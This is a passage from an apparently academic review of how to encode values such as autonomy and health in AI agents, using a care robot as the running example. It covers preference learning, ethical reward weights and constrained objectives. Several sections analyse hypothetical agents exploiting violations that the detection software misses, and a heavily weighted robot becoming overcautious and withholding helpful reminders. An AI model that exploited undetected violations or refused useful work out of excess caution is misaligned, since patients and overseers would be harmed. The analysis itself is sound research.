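The review's example of an implicit value is a program for allocating places in publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2023) includes a version of the code, written in answer set programming. A pupil normally has to meet one requirement from each of two lists. The first covers large families, certain social benefits, and a parent or sibling with a disability. The second covers a sibling at the school, a guardian who works there, a relative who used to attend, and a home in the right district. Pupils who move from a non-bilingual school into a bilingual stream also need an English certificate, the closest requirement in this code to a grade.

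Morgan and Wyner describe the application's aim as educational equality, but equality does not appear in the rules. This limits what the program can explain. For one test pupil, it prints that the child may have a place because the family is large, a sibling attends the school and the child has the certificate. For another, it gives the missing certificate as the reason for rejection. Parents can use such an answer to spot a mistake in the records. But the program can't explain why large families should come first, because the lawmakers' reason is not encoded in the rules.

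An official also could not use the program to check whether a rule still serves equality. The rule about relatives who used to attend arguably works against equality, since it favours families who have long lived in the area. The program treats this rule exactly like the one about living in the district.

There is a good argument for leaving equality out. Arias and colleagues explain that when the law fixes the criteria for a decision, officials must apply them and may not add their own. A program that reinterpreted the admission rules in light of equality would be taking over the legislature's job. The omission is therefore much easier to defend in a tool for awarding places than in one for reviewing the rules.

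One value, diversity, does appear in the code by name. Schools may add their own criterion if it is lawful and fits the purpose of the procedure. The program treats a criterion as fitting that purpose if it promotes diversity. One test pupil gets a place under a criterion for foreign students. Another is turned down under a criterion for a particular ethnic group, a criterion the program lists as promoting diversity but also as racial discrimination.

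In these cases the printed explanation does cite a value, but "promotes diversity" is a fact that the programmers entered for each criterion. The program never checks whether the school's intake becomes more diverse, so naming the value makes it explicit without giving it a testable meaning.

*Value awareness and process automation*, a follow-up proposal by Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, would supply such a meaning by adding a function that measures educational equality. Officials could then compare Madrid's admission rules with those of Ceuta and Melilla, or use the program to generate suggested points for each criterion. The work is still in progress, and the paper reports no measurements. The hardest part would be choosing the function, because equality could mean that every applicant has the same chance of a place or that schools share poorer pupils evenly, and these two definitions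 can favour different rules.

### Promotion and demotion

A common way to make a named value computable is to label each change of state with the values it promotes, demotes or leaves alone. Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply this to the puzzle of a farmer who must get seeds, a chicken and a dog across a river. Each crossing can promote or demote values such as making progress and keeping the animals happy. The farmer may get everything across by choosing crossings that promote these values, even though the program doesn't include that goal.

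The labels are easy to write but don't show how much an action promotes or demotes a value. Compared with leaving the patient alone, a reminder puts some pressure on the patient and makes them more likely to take the pill, so it demotes autonomy and promotes health. Notifying the nurse gets the same labels. A robot given only the labels could not tell these two actions apart, but it could with the scores, which are 4 and 4 for the reminder and 0 and 10 for notifying the nurse.

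Labels also depend on the point of comparison. Accepting the patient's refusal to take the pill looks neutral when compared with the patient's health a minute earlier, but it demotes health when compared with the patient taking the pill that evening.

Doctors disagree about which values a clinical option promotes or violates. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built a set of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. They labelled every option as promoting, violating or being neutral towards each of four values: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. Eight physicians then labelled the options again, with two or three physicians on each case, and pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels. They rarely disagreed about whether an option promoted or violated a value; in 83% of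 the disagreements, one physician thought the option was neutral towards the value and the other did not.

Disagreements of this sort matter because Chandak and colleagues use the labels to work out how much weight people give each value. They count "promotes" as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "violates" as −1, and take the difference Δ between the two options on each value. They then look for the weights w that best predict which option people choose:

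log-odds of choosing the first option = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …

Suppose that half of a group of doctors would accept the patient's refusal of the dose and half would notify the nurse, so the log-odds are 0. If accepting promotes autonomy and violates health, and notifying does the reverse, the differences are 2 for autonomy and −2 for health, so the two values must have equal weight. If accepting is instead labelled neutral towards health, the differences become 2 and −1, and the same even split implies that the doctors give health twice as much weight as autonomy. Fitting 50 cases together should reduce such shifts, but the estimated weights still depend on the labels.

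### Rankings, weights and units

Once each value has a meaning, the robot's program must also specify how much each one matters. A total ranking orders every pair of values, while a partial ranking leaves some pairs unordered. For example, a nurse might rank health above both autonomy and privacy without ordering those two. The robot can then use the ranking to resolve a conflict between health and privacy, but not one between autonomy and privacy. Value-based argumentation, discussed later, commonly uses rankings to decide which arguments to accept.

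Numerical weights carry more information than a ranking. The daughter and the nurse both rank health above autonomy, but their weights on health are 0.7 and 0.8. Weights also let a large gain on a less important value make up for a small loss on a more important one. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

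| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The highway wins even though it is slower. If the driver had ranked efficiency first and followed the ranking strictly, the city route would have won.

The result also depends on the units, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn. If the designer measures fuel in units twice as large, the fuel scores shrink to −1.0 and −0.6, the totals become −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the highway, and the city route wins. "Twice as important" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the scales. Likewise, if a health score of 10 just means "the best of tonight's three actions", the care robot treats a missed vitamin pill as seriously as a missed heart drug.

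### Schwartz's ten values

Designers can use an existing list of values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten that recur across cultures: security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition and conformity. His theory also describes how they relate. For example, power tends to conflict with benevolence, while conformity and security are compatible.

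According to Morgan and Wyner, many articles use only a few of the ten values, which discards most of the relations between them. Some recent work uses all ten and lets related values strengthen or weaken each other's effect on a decision. This is closer to the theory, in which people's behaviour comes from trade-offs between values and not from each value separately.

The list helps much less with defining what each value means. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) consider it a good starting point but think its values are usually too abstract to link directly to behaviour. They imagine a polluting factory that one person defends because jobs are good for the community and another opposes because pollution is bad for the community, so both appeal to the same value. Similarly, benevolence could lead a robot to leave a tired patient in peace or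 to fetch the nurse. Autonomy resembles self-direction, but health has no separate entry. Even a robot programmed with all ten values would still need a test for each.

### Learning what a value means

Designers can also either state what a value means or have a program learn it. If they state it as a test, such as "did the robot obey the refusal?", the daughter can read the test and object that her parent refused without understanding the question. People who can't define autonomy may still be able to say which of two evenings respected it more, and a program can learn a test from those judgments. But the learned test is often a neural network, which the daughter can't read.

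Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep a value's meaning, which they call its grounding, separate from its weight by learning the two in separate steps. In the first step, the program receives pairs of trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, together with a judgment of how much better one of them serves a single value. It then adjusts its scores for that value until this formula reproduces the judgments:

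preference for A over B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Equal scores give 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, accepting the refusal scores 1.0 for obedience and reminding scores 0.4, which gives about 0.65. The program needs the strength of each preference because the weights will later trade one value's scores against another's. It also needs comparisons, because someone who always picks the best of three options reveals nothing about how the other two compare.

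In the second step, the program observes a particular agent's behaviour and searches for the weights that would make it the best available. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

The researchers tested both steps on simulated agents. In one simulation, firefighters balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at almost any cost). The program learned what each value meant from 10,000 compared pairs of trajectories. It then ordered new pairs correctly in more than 98% of cases for every set of weights tested, and recovered the firefighters' weights to within about 0.002.

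The other simulation used part of Shanghai's road network and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned the meanings almost perfectly and reproduced the drivers' routes, but it got some of the weights badly wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program's estimates were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads also save fuel, so a driver who cares only about time and comfort can choose the same routes as one who also cares about the environment.

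The estimated weights predicted this driver's preferences between randomly chosen routes 95% of the time, which may be good enough for a navigation system, but they would be a poor guide to what the driver values. A care robot learning from nurses could make the same mistake. If the nurses always explain the risks before they accept a refusal, their behavior doesn't show whether they care about obeying patients or informing them.

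These tests were also easier than real life because the program estimated the weights using the exact probability of each of an agent's actions. A designer on a ward would have only a record of what people did.

### Learning the values of a group

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from individuals to a society in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. They describe a society's value system as one shared meaning for each value plus several sets of weights, one for each group of people. Because a separate set for every person represents everyone best but a single set is simplest, they compromise by looking for a few groups whose preferences clearly differ. They tested the method on real data about travellers' choices between train journeys.

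*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to agents that make a series of choices. The program first estimates the meanings, the groups and their weights from stored comparisons. While it learns how each group would want it to act, it keeps showing agents new pairs of trajectories. The agents judge which trajectory serves each value better and which they prefer overall, and the program uses their answers to revise these estimates.

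The researchers tested it on simulated firefighters and on simulated car drivers who care about reaching their destination, pedestrians' safety and comfort.

| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 15 | 28 |
| Different sets of weights among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups the program found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Agents' overall preferences predicted correctly | 97% | 91% |
| Judgments about single values predicted correctly | 95–97% | 75–89% |

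An existing method reached 92% and 89% on overall preferences. The new program did worst on judgments about the meaning of comfort, getting a quarter of them wrong. It also merged the drivers' 14 sets of weights into about five groups with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that many of the sets led to similar preferences.

Both 2026 papers assume that people largely agree on what each value means, and both give medicine as an example. The 59% agreement among physicians in the study by Chandak and colleagues makes this doubtful. Still, those physicians seldom contradicted each other outright, and the method needs only near-consensus. But the simulated agents all shared the same meanings by design, so the experiments do not test what happens when people disagree about them.

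In the refused-dose example, suppose a patient gives autonomy a weight of 0.8 and understands it as being well informed. This patient prefers a reminder to silent acceptance, by 8.8 to 0. If a program defines autonomy as obedience, only a weight below 0.4 fits that preference, so the program would wrongly infer that the patient doesn't care much about autonomy.

If the program also learns that the patient prefers a reminder over a call to the nurse, the weight must be above 0.6. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the designer can at least tell that something is wrong. Asking the patient directly which evening better respected their autonomy would reveal the misunderstanding before the program estimated any weights.

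## Adding values to a reward and setting their weight

Once a program can score how well each action serves a value, designers can add that score to the agent's reward. Suppose the care robot works for a week on a ward where patients at first refuse many of their doses. It receives a task reward of 1 each time a patient takes a dose they had refused, and an ethical reward of −1 each time it pressures a patient, for instance by exaggerating the danger of missing a dose.

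Researchers call an MDP with separate rewards like these a multi-objective MDP. Each policy in it has more than one return, such as "10 doses and an ethical score of −2". Such pairs don't settle what the robot should do, because one policy may secure more doses while another treats patients better. The common remedy is to multiply the ethical reward by a weight w and add it to the task reward at every step:

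R = R₀ + wRₑ

Here R₀ is the task reward and Rₑ the ethical reward. If a policy's expected returns are V₀ for the task and Vₑ for ethics, its combined return is V₀ + wVₑ. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same, so the result is an ordinary MDP that standard learning algorithms can handle.

Changing the reward is the most common way to make a learning agent behave ethically. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a review of the field by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), lists 22 papers that do this and eight that change the policy directly. One attraction is that the designer doesn't have to control how the agent learns. In *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto (2023) calls this the environment-designer approach, in which the designer sets the rewards so that an agent pursuing the largest return will end up behaving well. The thesis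 applies it to a survey chatbot like the one described earlier.

The robot's behavior then depends on the weight w. If w is too small, the robot pressures patients whenever doing so earns it more reward. Many designers tune the weight by hand, but it can also be calculated.

### Writing the ethical reward

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) presents a two-step method. The first step, reward specification, turns a moral value into numerical rewards. The second, ethical embedding, finds a weight for those rewards large enough to make the agent respect the value.

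In the first step, designers describe a value by a set of norms and a rating for actions. Ratings range from −1 for actions that strongly demote the value to 1 for actions that strongly promote it. The norms and ratings have to be consistent, so a prohibited action must have a negative rating and an obligatory action must have a rating of zero or higher.

The ethical reward for an action is the sum of two numbers:

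- a penalty of −1 for each norm the agent breaks, whether by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory
- a bonus equal to the action's rating, if that rating is positive.

For the care robot, the designers might prohibit pressuring a patient and rate explaining the risks of a missed dose at 0.5. The robot's reward then falls by 1 when it pressures a patient and rises by 0.5 when it explains the risks.

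The bonus encourages acts that are good but not required, which philosophers call supererogatory. Penalties alone would give the robot no ethical incentive to choose a careful explanation over a bare reminder. Bad but permitted actions get neither a penalty nor a bonus, because the researchers did not want to restrict the agent any further. Rating a curt tone at −0.5 therefore does not lower the robot's reward. To discourage curtness, the designers would have to prohibit it or reward politeness.

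The method covers one moral value at a time and assumes that the value's norms never contradict each other. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave systems of several values to future work. Autonomy and health conflict in the refused-dose example, so the designers can use the method only if they treat one as the ethical objective and leave the other in the task reward. The example leaves health in the task reward by counting doses as the task.

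### How large the weight must be

In this method, an ethical policy never breaks a norm and collects the highest possible total in bonuses. Several policies may qualify, and the agent should follow the one that does best at the task. The embedding step looks for a weight that makes this policy the best under the combined reward.

Let V₀* and Vₑ* be the task and ethical returns of the desired policy, and V₀ and Vₑ those of a policy that violates the value. The desired policy wins if

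V₀* + wVₑ* > V₀ + wVₑ

Moving the ethical terms to one side and the task terms to the other gives

w(Vₑ* − Vₑ) > V₀ − V₀*

The bracket is the ethical loss from switching to the violating policy. It is positive, so we can divide by it:

w > (V₀ − V₀*) / (Vₑ* − Vₑ)

In words, the weight must exceed the task reward gained by the violation divided by its ethical loss.

In an invented example without the bonuses, an honest robot secures 7 doses in a week with no violations, while a pressuring robot secures 10 doses with an ethical score of −2. Pressuring gains 3 doses but lowers the ethical score by 2, so w must exceed 3/2 = 1.5 for the honest robot to have the higher return. At w = 2, the honest robot's return is 7 and the pressuring robot's is 10 − 2 × 2 = 6.

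A real robot has more than two policies to choose from, and the weight must be large enough that the ethical policy scores higher than all the others. Suppose a third robot pressures only the patient who gives in most easily, and secures 9 doses with an ethical score of −1.

| Policy | Doses | Ethical score | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure twice | 10 | −2 | below 1 |
| Pressure once | 9 | −1 | between 1 and 2 |
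| Never pressure | 7 | 0 | above 2 |

The milder violation raises the threshold for the weight from 1.5 to 2. A single lie to the right patient gains 2 doses for an ethical loss of 1, which is more per unit of loss than the worst behaviour's 3 doses for a loss of 2. A designer who tested the weight only against the worst behaviour would have set it too low.

The algorithm first computes the convex hull, here the set of policies that are best for at least one positive weight. It then takes the policies with the highest and second-highest ethical returns and solves the inequality for those two. It can ignore the rest of the hull because, as the weight w rises, the policy with the second-highest ethical return is the last one that the ethical policy overtakes.

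### What the theorem guarantees

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prove in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a sufficient weight always exists if the MDP has finitely many states and actions and at least one fully ethical policy exists. With such a weight, every optimal policy under the combined reward is ethical and does as well at the task as any ethical policy can.

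The proof relies on a finite MDP having finitely many deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. It is enough to consider these policies. Each violating policy stops being optimal when the weight exceeds some threshold, so any weight above the largest threshold rules out all of them.

With infinitely many policies, there might be no largest threshold. For example, suppose a robot can apply any amount of pressure x between 0 and 1, gaining √x doses for an ethical loss of x. The weight must exceed √x/x = 1/√x to rule out a given x, and this bound grows without limit as x shrinks. So for any weight, a small enough amount of pressure still scores higher than none.

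The second condition is demanding because a single policy has to avoid every penalty and also earn the largest possible bonus. Suppose the robot gets a bonus for each patient to whom it explains the risks, but may not wake anyone up. If waking patients would let it explain the risks to more of them, no policy meets the condition and the theorem doesn't apply. A penalty of 1 and two bonuses of 0.5 cancel out, so the robot could break the norm and offset the penalty with explanations. Raising w wouldn't help, because w multiplies both the penalty and the bonuses.

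Some policies that compromise between objectives are not optimal at any weight, as the next section explains. Fully ethical policies do not have this problem, because no other policy scores higher on the ethical reward.

The guarantee also applies only to the MDP that the designers wrote down. Suppose that, in the original two-robot example with w = 2, the designers misjudged the patients and pressure actually secures 14 doses. The pressuring robot then gets 14 − 4 = 10, while the honest robot gets 7. The threshold rises to 7/2 = 3.5, so pressure is optimal on the ward even though w = 2 was sufficient in the model.

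Missed violations have the same effect. If pressure secures 10 doses but the robot's software detects only half of the violations, the recorded ethical score is −1. The pressuring robot gets 10 − 2 = 8 and again scores higher than the honest one. To prevent this, the weight would have to exceed 3. If the software detected one violation in ten, the weight would have to exceed 15, and if it detected none, no weight would work. An agent that optimises strongly is likely to find violations that the software misses, a problem discussed later with other encoding mistakes.

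Finally, the theorem describes only the best policy, not how the agent learns it. An agent that learns by trial and error breaks norms during training, because it has to incur a penalty before it can learn from it. A robot trained on a real ward would pressure patients before it learned to stop, so the designers would want to train it in a simulation. The simulation would have to model accurately how patients respond to pressure.

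### The public civility game

The researchers illustrate the method with a small grid world. Two agents are walking to their destinations when the one on the left finds garbage in its way. It can push the garbage aside, which may hit the other agent, or take it to a bin, which is safe but slower. The left agent learns, while the other follows a fixed routine with a little randomness at the start.

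The learning agent gets a reward of 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. For civility, the value being encoded, it gets a penalty of −1 for hitting the other agent with garbage and a bonus of 1 for putting the garbage in the bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found three policies on the convex hull.

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
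| Ignore civility | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The threshold comes from the last two rows: (1.43 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.12) = 7. As in the ward example, the policy that takes the largest weight to rule out is one that behaves fairly well. A weight of about 5.5 is enough to rule out the agent that ignores civility altogether.

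The researchers then trained the agent with a weight just above the threshold. They used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. In fewer than 1,500 episodes, the agent settled on taking the garbage to the bin on the way to its destination.

The bonus of 1 appears in the table as 0.24 because of discounting. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.7, and 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, so the bonus arrives four steps after the start. The task returns imply that the civil agent reaches its destination two steps later than the uncivil one. Without discounting, this delay would lower the civil agent's task return by 2 points, and the bonus would count in full. A weight of 2/1.5 ≈ 1.3, instead of 5.5, would then be enough for the civil policy to match the uncivil one. The discount factor therefore affects how much incentive the agent needs to be civil, although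 designers usually treat it as a technical setting.

The threshold of 7 also depends on the units, as the driver's weights on time and fuel did. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar set the penalty and bonus at 10 instead of 1 and got a threshold of 0.7. The agent learns the same civil behaviour in both versions.

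The game demonstrates the arithmetic clearly but is weak evidence about practice. Vishwanath and colleagues found it in four papers, all by the same team. They also report that research teams rarely share test settings, and that most compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics. Such a comparison can show that an ethical reward changes behaviour, but not that it works better than other ways of encoding the same value.

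### Several agents at once

A weight that works for one agent may fail when other agents are also learning, because each agent's best policy can depend on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) extend the method to this case in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, looking for a weight that makes ethical behaviour the best choice for every agent, whatever the others do.

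The extension needs the stronger assumption that each agent has an ethical policy that remains best whatever the other agents do. To compute the weight, the researchers also assume that only some of the agents are needed to achieve the ethical goal, as when one passer-by can rescue a drowning child. They fix the behaviour of all agents but one to be ethical, calculate the weight that the remaining agent needs, and repeat this for each agent. They then give every agent the largest of these weights.

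They tested the extension on a game in which two agents gather apples and each needs 10 to survive. When both reach the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. The value is beneficence, which agents can act on by donating apples to a shared box. An agent with apples to spare earns a bonus of 0.7 for donating one but loses 1 from its task reward. An agent that takes from the box when it already has enough gets a penalty of −1.

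Donating therefore brings an immediate reward of 0.7w − 1, which is positive only if w exceeds about 1.43. The full calculation, which includes later consequences, gave higher thresholds. With room for five apples in the box, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the other 1.6, so both got 2.6. The common weight was 2.2 with room for one apple and 1.9 with room for 15, so even changing the size of the box meant recalculating the weight.

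Both agents survived in 40% of the simulations without the ethical reward and in all of them with it, whatever the size of the box. But with the largest box, about 15 of the roughly 42 apples were still in it at the end. The agents got the bonus for donating whether or not anyone needed the apple, so they kept filling the box after both had enough.

Exact calculation becomes impossible in larger worlds. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, criticise the earlier method for assuming that agents see the whole state and learn a perfect policy. They built a version of the apple game with five agents and more than 10⁶⁴ states, and searched for the weight by trial:

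1. Train the agents with an algorithm that always puts the ethical reward first, and record their ethical return.
2. Pick a weight halfway between 0 and 10, and train ordinary agents on the combined reward.
3. If their ethical return comes close enough to the recorded one, try a lower weight, and otherwise a higher one.
4. Keep halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.2.

The search gave a weight of 2.5 when two of the five agents were efficient gatherers and 1.72 when four were. With these weights, all five newly trained agents survived in 100% and 98% of runs respectively, compared with 10% and 66% for agents trained without the ethical reward. This is much better evidence that the approach can work beyond toy problems, but the theorem no longer guarantees the result. The search finds a weight at which the trained agents did well enough, so a better learning algorithm might still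 find a violation that earns more reward.

### A weight is an exchange rate

At w = 2, the care robot's penalty for one violation equals its reward for two doses. It will pressure a patient if this secures more than two extra doses and refrain if it secures fewer. With a sufficient weight, the robot still makes this trade-off, but the penalty exceeds anything it could gain from a violation in the designers' model. It will commit a violation if it encounters an opportunity outside that model where the gain exceeds the penalty.

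The stakeholders' own weights also set exchange rates. The patient gives autonomy a weight of 0.8 and health 0.2, so one point of autonomy is worth four points of health. For the daughter it is worth 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 points, and for the nurse 0.25. Suppose that a dose adds one point of health and a violation removes one point of autonomy. When the choice is only between the honest and the pressuring robot, the threshold is 1.5.

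| Source of the weight | w | Honest robot | Pressuring robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Daughter | 0.43 | 7 | 9.1 |
| Nurse | 0.25 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Average of the three | 0.76 | 7 | 8.5 |

Only the patient's values produce an honest robot. If the designers average the three people's weights, the robot pressures patients.

The embedding method would use none of these four weights and would calculate its own. It assumes that the agent must never break the norm and works out how much incentive this takes. The result depends on how much reward the agent could gain by breaking the norm, and doesn't measure how much anyone values autonomy. The stakeholders must therefore agree that the norm against pressure comes first before the designers use this method. If the stakeholders want autonomy weighed against health, the designers should use their exchange rate and accept that the robot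 will sometimes apply pressure.

### What a very large weight does

In the exact theory, all weights above the threshold lead to the same optimal behaviour, so a designer who is unsure of the model might choose w = 1,000 to be safe. This protects against the first two errors described above, because honesty is still optimal if pressure secures 14 doses or if the software misses half of the violations.

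But a very large weight makes learning harder. The agent has to estimate the return from each action using a limited number of noisy trials. At w = 1,000, one chance penalty shifts an estimate far more than a dose does, so the robot may take very long to learn which kind of reminder works best. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues warn that an excessive weight can make agents disregard their own task completely, so they look for the smallest sufficient weight. In experiments by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, weights of 5 or more noticeably reduced the agents' task returns and improved their ethical returns only slightly.

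A large weight can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose even an honest reminder occasionally upsets a confused patient, and the software records this as pressure. The honest robot still secures 7 doses a week, but its expected ethical score is now −0.1. A robot that never reminds anyone secures 4 doses and has a perfect score of 0.

| Policy | Doses | Ethical score | Return at w = 2 | Return at w = 100 |
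|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 10 | −2 | 6 | −190 |
| Honest reminders | 7 | −0.1 | 6.8 | −3 |
| No reminders | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The robot gives honest reminders at w = 2 and none at w = 100. The behavior changes at w = 3/0.1 = 30. Above that weight, patients who would have been glad of a reminder miss their doses because the robot avoids a small risk of upsetting someone.

The embedding method would also produce the silent robot. Its definition of an ethical policy allows no expected penalties, however unlikely the violation, so it would require a weight above 30. To get honest reminders, the designers have to tolerate an occasional violation and choose a weight between about 1.6 and 30.

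## Using limits and priorities instead of weights

Reminding the patient later is the only response to the refused dose that promotes both autonomy and health. But, as before, no weighted sum ranks it first, because the autonomy weight would have to be both below 0.4 (to beat accepting) and above 0.6 (to beat notifying). Designers who want the agent to choose the reminder need a different kind of objective.

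### The convex hull

On a graph with autonomy on the horizontal axis and health on the vertical axis, accepting is at (10, 0), notifying is at (0, 10) and reminding is at (4, 4). The straight line from accepting to notifying passes through (5, 5), so reminding lies below it. For any given weights, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means sliding that line outwards, keeping its slope fixed, until it reaches the last of the three points. Whatever the slope, that last point is accepting or notifying.

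Only accepting and notifying are therefore on the convex hull, the set of policies that are best under some choice of weights. Reminding is outside the hull but on the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. Neither accepting nor notifying dominates reminding, since each scores 0 on a value where reminding scores 4. If reminding scored (6, 6), it would be on the hull, because it would be best for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

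It can be reasonable to prefer a policy outside the hull. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two sets of clients, even though no pair of mineral prices would make it the most valuable choice.

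The same thing happens in ordinary optimisation. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints in deep learning, gives the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x no higher than a small limit ε. The solution is the x at which sin x equals ε. If the limit is replaced with a penalty, so that the designer minimises cos x + c sin x, no value of c gives that solution. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. When c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which gives up more of the objective than the limit requires.

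Designers could still add the two scores but take the square root of each first. Accepting and notifying then get 3.2 each, and reminding gets 4. This works for a single decision, but over many evenings they would have to decide whether to take the square roots before or after averaging, and that choice changes what the robot does.

### Limits, priorities and the worst-served value

A constrained MDP has one reward to maximise and others that must reach set levels. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

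maximise V₀, subject to V₁ ≥ c₁, V₂ ≥ c₂, …

Here each V is a policy's long-run average reward of one kind, and each c is the required level. Suppose the robot must maximise autonomy while keeping health at 4 or more, and must respond the same way every evening. Accepting fails the health requirement. Reminding and notifying both meet it, and reminding scores higher on autonomy, so the robot reminds the patient.

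Unlike a weight, a lower limit on health rules out any option that falls below it, however much autonomy that option offers, and gives no credit for health above it. The designers therefore don't have to decide how much autonomy a unit of health is worth. They do have to decide how much health is enough, and that choice can greatly affect autonomy. If they raise the limit from 4 to 5, only notifying qualifies, and autonomy falls from 4 to 0.

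Limits also let stakeholders protect what they care about most. If the nurse requires a health score of at least 4 and the patient an autonomy score of at least 4, only reminding satisfies both. If the patient raises the autonomy minimum to 5, no action satisfies both limits, although a weighted sum always gives an answer.

Under a strict priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering, the agent maximises the most important value first and uses the next one only to choose among policies that tie. If autonomy comes first, the robot accepts the refusal, and if health comes first, it notifies the nurse. It does not remind the patient under either ordering.

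*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives Asimov's laws as an example of a task that needs such an ordering, and presents learning algorithms that follow one. In the earlier home robot example, adding up the scores made the robot obey a harmful order by 3 to 2. If preventing harm comes first, the robot compares only the scores for preventing harm, which are −2 for obeying and 2 for declining, so it declines regardless of its score for obedience.

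The drawback is that a tiny gain on the first value outweighs any loss on the second. Suppose the care robot could also explain the risks before accepting, which would score 9.9 on autonomy and 9 on health. With autonomy first, it would still accept without explaining them, because that scores 10 on autonomy.

A thresholded ordering avoids this by counting the first value only up to a set level. With autonomy first and a threshold of 4, accepting and reminding both pass, and the robot reminds the patient because that serves health better. This is harder to learn than a weighted sum. Most learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a policy into the next reward and the value of what follows. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) points out that the equation doesn't apply here, so the few earlier methods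 were heuristics without guarantees, and some agents trained with them failed to reach the goal. The paper suggests improvements and a new algorithm, which it says has the potential to solve these problems.

Priorities can also rank whole moral theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) tests this on a story about theft, using theories such as an absolute ban on stealing and a version that allows stealing with compensation. In the paper, planning generally took longer as the number of moral considerations grew.

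Another option is to choose the action whose lowest score on any value is highest. Accepting and notifying both have a lowest score of 0 and reminding has 4, so the robot reminds the patient. This rule resembles the earlier one that protects the worst-off person, but compares values instead of people. It has the same weakness, because it treats a 4 on autonomy as equal to a 4 on health. If the designers had scored autonomy from 5 to 15 instead of 0 to 10, notifying would have a lowest score of 5 and would win. Limits and strict priorities avoid this problem because they never compare a score on one value with a score on another.

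| Rule | The robot's choice |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, autonomy weight above 0.5 | Accept |
| Weighted sum, autonomy weight below 0.5 | Notify |
| Most autonomy, with health at least 4 | Remind |
| Most health, with autonomy at least 4 | Remind |
| Autonomy first, then health | Accept |
| Health first, then autonomy | Notify |
| Autonomy first up to 4, then health | Remind |
| Highest score on the worst-served value | Remind |

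### When to take the average

The table assumes that the robot does the same thing every evening. Suppose instead that it tosses a coin each evening to choose between accepting and notifying. Its average scores are then 5 for autonomy and 5 for health, both higher than the scores for reminding, but on any given evening one of the two values scores zero.

Whether the coin toss is better depends on whether the designers average the scores before or after judging them. Let G be the list of returns from one episode, with one return for each value, and let u be the utility function, the rule that turns such a list into a single number. E stands for the expected value, or average over episodes. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguish two criteria:

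Scalarised expected returns (SER) = u(E[G])

Expected scalarised returns (ESR) = E[u(G)]

SER averages the returns and then applies the utility function u. ESR applies u to each episode's returns and then averages the results. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it matters if u is the score of the worst-served value and each evening is one episode.

| Policy | Average scores | SER | ESR |
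|---|---|---|---|
| Remind every evening | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Accept or notify with equal chance | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

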